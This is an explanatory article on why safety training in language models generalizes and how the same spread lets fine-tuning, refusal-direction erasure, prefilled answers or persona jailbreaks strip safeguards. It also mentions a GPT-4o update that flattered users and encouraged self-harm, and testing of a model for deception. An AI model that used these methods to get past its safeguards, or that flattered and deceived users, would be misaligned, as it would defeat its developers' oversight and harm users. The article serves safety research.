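# When safety training should generalize broadly and when generalization helps an attacker

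## The two goals and the kinds of access an attacker may have

Developers use safety training to teach an AI language model to refuse harmful requests, be honest and generally behave well. They can show the model only a small sample of the situations it will meet in use, so they rely on generalization, in which a trained change carries over to inputs or behaviours that were not in the training data. However, researchers who study tampering (changing a model's weights or internal states in ways that weaken its safeguards) would rather keep safety changes separate, because if the changes are linked, undoing one may undo the rest. How far a safety change should spread matters in practice to anyone who builds a model, adapts one for customers or judges whether one is safe.

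### How a model acquires its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called its weight, and training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers train models in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the first stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model is trained on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in a particular way. Post-training then prepares it for use. Much of post-training is fine-tuning,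 which changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers in the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. The reward may come from human raters or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check.

A developer can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 represents the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices, which together hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers makes it inexpensive for attackers, as well as legitimate users such as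 hospitals, to adapt a large model.

Most safety work on the model itself happens in post-training. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Character training aims more broadly to instill stable traits and values instead of rules for particular requests. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, so that it could not give a good answer even if it complied with a harmful request.

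### What it means for a change to spread

Suppose a developer wants a model that refuses questions about building weapons, refuses to help with fraud and tells the truth. The developer's only training examples are refusals of a few thousand English questions about weapons.

A model trained to refuse weapons questions may refuse them even when they are asked in Swahili or buried in a short story. It may also begin to refuse requests for help with fraud, and perhaps lie less, although nobody trained it to do either. Coupling, sometimes called trait entanglement, is the degree to which training one behaviour also changes another. Without coupling, the model would refuse weapons questions but remain as willing to write a scam email as it was before.

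The same terms apply when someone removes a safeguard, for example by fine-tuning the finished model to answer weapons questions. Under strong coupling, this fine-tuning also weakens the model's honesty and its refusals to help with fraud, whereas with no coupling the model still refuses to help with fraud and still tells the truth.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) offers a way to measure this. The experimenters first train a model on documents about a fictitious character who has two distinct behaviours. They then fine-tune the model to show one behaviour and check whether the other emerges. Since it might have emerged anyway, they run the same fine-tuning on a model that never saw the documents. The coupling is the difference between the two models in how much the second behaviour emerges. For the example above, the documents would describe someone who refuses weapons questions and never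 lies, and the experimenters would test whether training the refusals alone makes the model more truthful than the same training does without the documents.

Coupling can also arise when nobody intends it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning can amplify or suppress a trait that the reward does not target. Their formalism leads to the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average of a trait under selection. In its simplest form:

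change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)

Here *z* is the amount of the trait in an answer, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose that before training, a model refuses half of all fraud requests, and that 90% of its refusals and 60% of its other answers are truthful, so 75% of its answers are truthful overall. If training that rewards only refusal raises the refusal rate to 80%, truthfulness rises to 84% as well. If the refusals had been less truthful than the other answers (because they were full of false excuses, for example), the same training would have made the model less truthful.

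Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on language models and found that its estimates closely tracked the traits they measured. But the equation describes shifts among the answers a model gives in training, and does not predict whether the extra truthfulness carries over to requests about other subjects.

### Why developers want spread and defenders want separation

Alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) needs generalization because nobody can write a training example for every situation. Even a perfect training signal does not guarantee good behaviour in every unseen context, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In some studies, for example, chatbots acted harmfully more often when working in a language that was rare in their training data. Developers can fix such failures with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the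 model to handle them. But they need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones, so developers would never finish fixing them one at a time. One initiative collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

The case for separation starts with an attacker who can change the model's weights. If weapons refusals, fraud refusals and honesty all depend on the same thing inside the model, the attacker can remove all three by training against one. If they are separate, the attacker has to train against each of them, which takes more data and effort. This matters because tamper resistance depends on how much effort an attacker needs to tamper successfully while keeping the model useful.

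Separating safeguards does little to protect the one under attack, though. Someone who wants only weapons answers is not hindered if the model still refuses to help with fraud. Separation limits how many other safeguards fail along with the first, and a developer might prefer to make every change to the weights harder instead. So tamper resistance seems to need separation, but the link is looser than the one between alignment and generalization. The two goals conflict outright only if whatever makes a safeguard generalize also makes its removal generalize, which there are some reasons to expect.

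### Three kinds of access

How much of this matters depends on the attacker's access to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For safeguards, the important steps are from prompting the model to fine-tuning it through a service, and from there to downloading its weights.

| Access | What an attacker can change | Safeguards in the weights | Filters outside the model | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
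|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The wording of requests | Intact, though some wordings get past them | Stay on | Yes |
| Fine-tuning service run by the developer | The weights, by way of training data that the developer can inspect | May weaken | Can stay on | Yes |
| Downloaded weights | Everything | May weaken or disappear | The user can switch them off | No |

An attacker who can only send prompts looks for a jailbreak, a wording that gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The weights do not change, so the model still refuses the next user as before. The developer can also watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to its previous version after outside evaluation found that an April 2025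 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies data, and the developer trains the model and keeps the weights. The customer's data can still weaken the model's refusals, and in several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers weakened models this way. The developer can screen the data first, but reliably detecting disguised harmful data is still an open problem. The developer also keeps control over the resulting model, including any filters around it.

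Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot control what they do with it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies stay in circulation. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can therefore only make removing them sufficiently laborious.

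Attackers may also get around these limits on access. They may use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the same access as someone who downloaded an open-weight model, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

### Filters outside the model

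Some of the strongest safeguards on hosted models are outside the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presents two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's technical documentation, that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

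When it launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic explained how such safeguards work. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic could remove the filters for one field and leave the others in place. Cyber defenders received the model without the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic planned a version for biology researchers that dropped the biology and chemistry filters but kept the cybersecurity ones.

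Removing one filter doesn't affect the others, because none of them is part of the model. But Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, so they share its tendencies. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and found a low level. It therefore expected a similar level in Fable 5.

The arrangement works only while Anthropic runs the model. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights, and all of the filters could be disabled at once. In the running example, a hosted model could have one filter for weapons and another for fraud, but a downloaded copy would have only whatever refusals training had put into the weights. Even on a hosted model, honesty is harder to protect with an external filter, because the filter would have to determine which statements are false.

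### Accidents and attacks

Safeguards can also weaken without an attacker. A company might fine-tune the example model on medical notes, with nothing about weapons or fraud in the data, and then find that it refuses less often. Casper and colleagues report that benign fine-tuning has brought out harmful behaviour even in models that were relatively safe on release, as has adversarial fine-tuning, which is done on purpose to remove safeguards or restore removed knowledge.

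The two cases call for different defences. The company wants its safeguards to survive, so it will accept a slower training method, test the result, and leave the filters on even when it has downloaded the weights and could remove them. Releasing filters with an open-weight model is well worth doing for such users. An attacker will do none of this, and can keep trying other data until something works. Showing that a defence holds up against ordinary customer data therefore doesn't show that it will stop an attacker.

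Developers sometimes take the attacker's role themselves. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes "malicious fine-tuning" of the company's open-weight model gpt-oss. The researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and on hacking challenges, to make it as capable as possible in both fields. They wanted to measure the model's capabilities rather than its willingness to help.

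### Dispositions and knowledge

Refusal training targets a model's dispositions, meaning what it is willing to do. The example model declines to explain a weapon, but the explanation is still in its weights, so an attacker who restores the willingness also gets the explanation. Unlearning and filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data target the model's knowledge, meaning what it is able to do. An attacker then has to put the knowledge back, which requires finding data that contains it.

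Limiting what a model knows, where that is an option, seems to be the better way to build a lasting safeguard. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering out data on entire fields of science or engineering can build more durable safeguards into a model, but that filtering for niche science topics or for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not.

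That helps with only part of the example. Weapons expertise is partly specialised knowledge that a developer could leave out. Fraud draws mostly on ordinary skills, such as writing a persuasive letter or knowing how banks deal with their customers, and a model without them would be of little use. Casper and colleagues raise the same difficulty for computer security, where attack and defence rely on much the same skills. Honesty is purely a disposition, so there is no knowledge to remove.

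Even for weapons, a model's lack of knowledge is only a partial defence. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained to be ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper with the answer. Whether a model agrees to use such a text to help someone again depends on its disposition.

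## Why training that spreads can be reversed over the same range

In the simplest mathematical account of training, the effect of removing a safeguard spreads exactly as far as the safeguard did, so generalization and tamper resistance conflict. That account holds only for small training steps. Real training departs from it, which sometimes helps the developer and sometimes the attacker.

### One training step and its mirror image

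Let *f*(*x*) be a score that is higher the more likely a model is to refuse request *x*. The score depends on the model's weights, and its gradient, ∇*f*(*x*), lists how much the score would change for a small increase in each weight. Suppose a developer trains the model to refuse another request, *x′*. Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes every weight in proportion to its entry in the gradient for *x′*:

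change in weights = η *s* ∇*f*(*x′*)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *s* is the training signal, which is positive when training pushes the score up and negative when it pushes the score down. To find the effect on the original request *x*, multiply the change in each weight by that weight's effect on *f*(*x*) and add up the results. That sum is a dot product:

change in *f*(*x*) ≈ η *s* *K*(*x*, *x′*), where *K*(*x*, *x′*) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x′*)

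*K* is the neural tangent kernel, named in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) uses the same derivation to study how language models change during fine-tuning.

A made-up model with two weights shows how training on one request affects others. Suppose the gradient of the refusal score is (2, 1) for a weapons request, (1, 2) for a fraud request and (1, −2) for a request to write a poem. The kernel is then 5 for weapons with itself, 4 for weapons with fraud and 0 for weapons with poetry. A training step on the weapons request that raises its refusal score by 0.5 also raises the score for fraud by 0.4 and doesn't change the score for the poem.

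If an attacker trains on the weapons request with the opposite signal, *s* changes sign and the kernel *K* stays the same, so the attacker's step undoes every change the developer's step made, on every request. The kernel is also symmetric, so training against fraud refusals weakens weapons refusals as much as training against weapons refusals weakens fraud refusals. A fine-tuning service that screens customers' data only for weapons would miss fraud data that weakens weapons refusals.

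For the formula to describe a whole training run, Malladi and colleagues require the score to change almost linearly at each step and the gradients to stay about the same as before training. In experiments on 14 language-understanding tasks, none of which tested safety, they found that fine-tuning often came close to meeting these conditions when they posed the task as filling in a blank, which resembles pretraining. They also studied Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight. Early in training, Adam's kernel is not symmetric, so training on weapons might affect behavior on fraud more than vice versa, but reversing the training signal still reverses every change.

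Over longer runs, the kernel changes. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that it stays nearly fixed only in sufficiently wide networks with small learning rates. The ranking of which examples influence which seems to stay stable more often. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes a network that learns to read handwritten digits. Teaching it one image of a 4 also makes it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, but hardly affects how it reads a 0. The size of the kernel changed a lot during training, but the ranking of which digits influence which stayed fairly stable.

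### Five behaviours and a training budget

The consequences for a developer depend on how much training the safeguards get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has five safety behaviours, each of which starts with a score of 0 and must reach 1. One unit of training on a behaviour raises its score by 1 and each of the other four scores by an amount called the cross-coupling. One unit of attack does the reverse, and a behaviour is erased when its score returns to 0.

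With a cross-coupling of 0.8, the developer can train a single behaviour by 1.25 units. That behaviour's score reaches 1.25, and the other four reach 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. An attacker who trains against the same behaviour by 1.25 units brings all five scores back to zero.

With a cross-coupling of 0.05, the developer has to train every behaviour. If each one gets *u* units, each score is *u* + 4 × 0.05*u* = 1.2*u*. Bringing every score to 1 therefore takes about 0.83 units per behaviour, or about 4.17 in total. One unit of attack then lowers one behaviour's score to 0 and the others to 0.95.

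The developer put more than three times as much training into the separate design, which makes separation look far safer here. If the coupled model also gets 4.17 units, spread evenly across the five behaviours, each score is 0.83 × (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 3.5. Erasing one behaviour then takes 3.5 units, and erasing all five takes 4.17, as it does in the separate design.

| Design | Units of training | Units to erase one behaviour | Scores of the others afterwards | Units to erase all five |
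|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled, trained just to the target | 1.25 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Separate, trained just to the target | 4.17 | 1 | 0.95 | 4.17 |
| Coupled, with the larger budget | 4.17 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 4.17 |

In this model, coupling hurts mainly when training stops once the target is reached. A coupled model reaches the target with few units of training, and erasing all its behaviours takes exactly as many units as training them did. With the larger budget, an attacker has to use 2.5 units before any score in the coupled model falls below 1. Erasing one of its behaviours takes 3.5 units, which would erase four of the five in the separate design. Coupling still does some damage, since the other four behaviours end up at 0.7 instead of 0.95.

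Developers do have reason to stop early, because extra refusal training in a strongly coupled model also raises the refusal score of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing such over-refusal, uses the kernel formula to estimate how training on one prompt changes the response to another. It applies the formula only to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, because a whole answer is a sequence of predictions and much harder to analyse.

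### Deleted facts that return

Working out which weights two training examples share takes a lot of computation in a large neural network. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studies knowledge-graph embeddings, a simpler system whose kernel has an explicit form. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". The embedding gives each entity and each relation a list of numbers, and computes how believable a triple is from its three lists. Facts about the same entity are therefore coupled through that entity's numbers.

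Existing methods delete a fact by changing the numbers that represent its entities, which also makes the embedding worse at other, true facts about them. When users later train the embedding on true facts, the numbers move back. This repairs the damage but also restores the deleted fact, even if nobody trains on that fact or intends to restore it. Some recovery is legitimate, because even a model retrained from scratch without the fact can partly infer it from related ones. But in one test of a deletion method called GraphDPO, the recovery beyond what the retrained model could infer was about as large as the original removal.

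Fazel and colleagues then used the kernel for defence. Their method predicts how later training will move each deleted fact's score and looks for a deletion that will survive that training. In their linear approximation, the share of a change that survives in a given direction is σ/(*k* + σ), where *k* measures how strongly that direction affects the facts in the later training, and σ is smaller the longer that training lasts. If *k* is nine times σ, for example, a tenth of the change survives. Their method reduced the excess recovery by 46–63% on one dataset and 50–82% on another, compared with the best existing method for knowledge graphs.

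Coupling through shared parameters can undo a change even without a reversed training signal, and a defender who can compute the coupling can partly prevent this. Language models can also regain removed knowledge after further fine-tuning, which is called relearning. But their facts do not depend on three neat lists of numbers, so it is unclear how well this defence would work for them.

### The alignment paradox

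West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, make a related argument that does not depend on the kernel. They begin with the idea that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad. Alignment training sharpens a model's distinction between the two. Once the model represents that distinction separately from other features of an answer, such as topic or style, it may be easier to switch the model's behaviour from good to bad without changing those features. They call this "sign inversion" and conclude that the better developers align a model, the easier they may make it for someone else to misalign.

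West and Aydin's clearest example uses a model's internal state, the long list of numbers from which it produces an answer. They imagine a question that could get a pro-Putin, neutral or anti-Putin answer. Whatever the prompt, the internal state just before a pro-Putin answer differs from the state before a neutral one by roughly the same offset, and the state before an anti-Putin answer differs by the opposite offset. Adding or subtracting this offset, known as a steering vector, changes the slant of the answers. The refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal states that largely determines whether it refuses, works in much the same way. West and Aydin argue that the better aligned a model is, the more accurately such a vector captures the difference between good and bad.

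They also describe how a user can draw a model into a misaligned persona (a consistent set of traits, values and style) using only prompts, and how someone can leave the model unchanged but have a second model rewrite its answers to fit opposing values. No training of the original model can prevent this rewriting.

An obvious objection is that this illustrates a tendency but does not prove a law. The published version of *The AI Alignment Paradox* is an opinion column that words its central claim with "may" and includes a request for other researchers to formalize the paradox. Its examples make a good case that people can invert aligned models, but the paradox is that a well-aligned model is supposed to be easier to invert than a poorly aligned one. The column supports that comparison with a schematic drawing of two models, not a measurement. The argument also addresses only the direction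 in which an attacker has to push, not how far. In the five-behaviour example, the coupled model with the larger budget has the same couplings as the one that barely reached the target, yet it takes over three times as much effort to erase.

### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

For theoretical support, West and Aydin turn to Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Wolf and colleagues treat a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Three numbers describe the mixture:

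- α is the share of the ill-behaved part before the model receives any prompt.
- β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. It is a lower limit on how strongly, on average, a sentence from the ill-behaved part points to that part as its source.
- γ is a limit on how well the ill-behaved part behaves, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It has to be below 0.

They prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average behaviour to within ε of γ or lower, and that the prompt needs about this many sentences:

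(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The length depends on the logarithm of 1/α because each sentence that fits the ill-behaved part better multiplies the odds of that part. So a few sentences may be enough to elicit even a very rare behaviour. The theorem does not apply if training has removed the behaviour altogether, which makes α zero.

Better alignment can make this prompt longer, by making bad behaviour rarer (a smaller α), or shorter, by separating bad behaviour more clearly from good behaviour (a larger β). For example, if α starts at 1%, ε is 0.1 and training makes β five times as large, α has to fall to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ to keep the length the same.

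The factor of five comes from experiments on two behaviours, in which Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times smaller in a pretrained model than in one that had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is the best evidence for the paradox, but it is indirect, because they could not extract the ill-behaved part of a real model and instead used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. They left the idea that alignment training makes bad behaviour easier to reach as an open conjecture.

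The formula also gives a length at which a successful prompt is guaranteed to exist. Shorter successful prompts may exist too, so a shorter guaranteed length does not show that real attacks have become easier. The theorem covers jailbreaks, where the model's weights stay fixed, so it does not directly show how easily someone can remove a safeguard by fine-tuning.

### How harmless fine-tuning can reach a safeguard

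*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a company fine-tunes a model on its own data, the protection that the kernel account seems to give refusal can fail as training goes on. On that account, if the gradients for the company's task are at right angles to those for refusal, the kernel is zero and the task should leave refusal alone. In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated directions nearly always come close to meeting this condition.

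They describe a safety skill, such as refusal, by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of that skill is approximately

½ Δθᵀ *F* Δθ

where *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's answers are to each possible change in the weights. Along a sharply curved direction, even a small move does a lot of damage, and along a flat one, the same move does almost none. If refusal depended on 100 sharp directions in a model with 3 billion weights, a random change would put on average only one thirty-millionth of its squared length into them.

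Fine-tuning is not random, however. Springer and colleagues define an "Alignment Instability Condition" with three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions contain almost all of the curvature, and each has a curvature of at least λ.
- Initial orthogonality: at the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those sensitive directions.
- Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least γ (unrelated to the γ of Wolf and colleagues).

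The weights then drift into the sensitive directions the way a car drifts sideways when its steering wheel is slightly turned. Write *g* for the fine-tuning gradient at the start and ∇*g* for how it changes as the weights move. After training for a short time *t*, the weights have moved by about

−*t* *g* + (*t*²/2) (∇*g*) *g*

The first term does not move the weights along the sensitive directions. The second term, an acceleration, moves them at least γ*t*²/2 along those directions. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so early on it is at least ½λ(γ*t*²/2)², or λγ²*t*⁴/8. Doubling *t* multiplies this bound by 16. Such damage is almost invisible at first and then looks sudden, which would fit reports of refusals that collapse within a few steps of fine-tuning.

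The result rests on strong assumptions:

- The original model is already optimal for the skill, although Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions will do.
- The model's outputs and the fine-tuning gradient change smoothly with the weights.
- Training follows gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- The time *t* is short.
- The small overlap that exists at the start, ε, is negligible. It can offset the drift by up to ε*t*, so the bound on the drift is empty until *t* exceeds about 2ε/γ.
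- The terms left out of the approximation are negligible too. This is a demanding condition, because the weights move a distance roughly proportional to *t*. An error that grows with the cube of that distance could be larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small.

The assumption of optimality also makes this failure different in kind from the one in the kernel account. At an optimum, moving either way along a sensitive direction does damage. The model has no surplus for an attacker to use up first, and the damage can occur without anyone reversing the original training signal.

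Harmless training data can seriously damage a model's safety, but it does not always do so. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Training all of Qwen's weights on 100 maths problems raised its harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42. The same training raised LLaMA's score only from 1.11 to 1.38, and training LLaMA on those problems with a LoRA adapter had no effect (1.10).

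The sensitivity of both models was concentrated in a few directions. The researchers scored how far the change from training overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the weights, the datasets that did more damage had higher scores, with one exception, but the score did not work for LoRA. The experiments did not measure γ or test whether the loss grows with *t*⁴, so they support the claim that safety is concentrated in a few directions more strongly than the claim about how training reaches those directions.

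*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) is more optimistic. It compares models before and after fine-tuning and finds that their responses to harmful content remain strongly correlated (above 0.77), while correlations on task and general data are low or negative. It hypothesizes that fine-tuning for a task leaves the region responsible for safety largely unchanged. The two findings may be compatible, because a correlation stays high if every response shifts by a similar amount, and a modest shift could be enough to turn refusals into answers.

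### What can break the symmetry

In the kernel account, removing a safeguard is the reverse of building it. Real training is nonlinear, partly because the training signal depends on what the model already does. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* explains that, with the standard loss, this signal is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the training answer. Suppose a model refuses a request with 99% probability and otherwise complies. The developer's next example of refusal gives a gap of 0.01, while the attacker's first example of compliance gives a gap of 0.99. At the same learning rate, the attacker's step is 99 times as strong as the developer's. This imbalance makes it harder to build up the kind of surplus that protected the coupled model in the five-behaviour example.

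Training a model to make an answer less likely also differs from training it to make one more likely. The upward push weakens as the answer approaches certainty, but the downward push does not weaken as the answer becomes rare. Direct preference optimization, a common method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, uses both. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the downward pushes make errors grow rapidly along sharply curved directions, which can make even the preferred answers less likely. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels would therefore not simply reverse the changes made by the developer's training.

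Missing knowledge is an exception that favours the developer, because a model that never learned the weapons answers has no earlier state from which an attacker could recover them. Fazel and colleagues cite a language model that was retrained without certain facts about fictitious authors and regained none of them when it was fine-tuned on harmless data. The protection is weaker when the missing facts follow from others the model knows, as they often do in a knowledge graph.

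The five-behaviour example also assumes that each unit of training is equally easy for the developer and the attacker. Either side may have more data or computing power, and the model's earlier training can favour one of them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that it favours the attacker, because pretraining uses far more data than safety training. In their theoretical model, a small amount of new training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens on the order of 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more. The derivation treats a model as a program for compressing data and assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution.

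One experiment tested this idea by saving three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then training earlier versions on the answers of later ones and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and a lower loss is only an indirect sign that a change is easier to make.

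In another experiment that bears on the value of surplus training, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, followed by between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster once the unsafe training began, and they ended up less safe than models with fewer safe examples. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The signal gap could explain some of the extra speed, but not why the models that started safer ended up less safe. In these tests, more safety data of the same kind did not give the protection that the five-behaviour example predicts.

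## Training a model to refuse

Developers usually start refusal training by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. They mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model that saw only refusals would learn to refuse too much. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a comparison of training methods, used 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset and 16,000 harmless ones. Developers may then use reinforcement learning, or train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Some also train it to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers.

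Including harmless examples in refusal training helps keep a model from refusing harmless requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, varied the weight on these examples when training Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google. The model answered 40.8% of harmless test requests when the examples had no weight and 94.5% when they had the highest weight. Its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack) rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

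Refusals have to generalize because no set of training examples covers every topic, wording and language. But if they generalize too broadly, the model will also refuse harmless requests, such as a student's chemistry questions.

### Where capabilities reach further than refusals

Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, which covers far more kinds of text than any safety dataset. The model can therefore handle many inputs on which nobody trained it to refuse. Researchers call this mismatched generalization. Suppose the example model learned Swahili in pretraining but saw refusals only in English. It can understand a weapons question in Swahili and knows enough to answer it, so whether it refuses depends on whether its refusal training generalizes from English to Swahili. A model that couldn't read Swahili wouldn't have this problem, so each new capability widens the range of inputs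 to which refusals must generalize.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) lists this as one of two ways in which refusals fail, following a 2023 analysis by Wei and colleagues. The other is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and some requests appeal so strongly to helpfulness that the model complies when it should refuse. Refusal examples in more languages would help with the first problem but not obviously with the second.

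### History: two findings from 2024

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal states on harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference between the averages:

refusal direction = average state on harmful instructions − average state on harmless instructions

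This gives one candidate for each layer and token position they examined, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests; one declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Erasing the candidate made the models answer harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities.

With the direction erased, Llama-2 7B fulfilled 22.6% of harmful test requests when it had its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and 79.9% without it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. Anyone with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open-weight models.

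*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such openings greatly reduce harmful answers even in a model with no safety training. When the researchers started the Llama-2 base model's answers with a refusal phrase, the share of requests it answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%.

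The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if the probability of the rest given that token doesn't change. But once the first token is in place, only the probability of the rest matters. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57.0% when the first 40 were.

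Qi and colleagues attribute this shallow safety to how developers train refusals. People who write example answers don't write one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then declines. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalize what would follow.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

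Later researchers confirmed that a single direction can control refusal, but they also found others that can. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also point out that two directions at right angles can still influence each other, because later layers mix them. Even when they required that intervening on one direction leave the others unaffected, they found several directions that control refusal.

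Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction in a model's internal states for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to assist with crime, to give professional advice and to answer incomplete questions. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any one of them, at the strength they report, made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced, from a terse expression of confusion to a legal disclaimer. When the researchers broke the internal states down into simpler features, they found a small core that all 11 kinds share and a long tail of features specific to a style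 or subject.

A model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the same separation in five model families, although in Llama-3.1-8B it is clear only in the later layers. They also found that jailbreaks differ in which signal they suppress. One that gives the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal strong, one that rewrites the request did the opposite, and one that disguises the request as code suppressed both.

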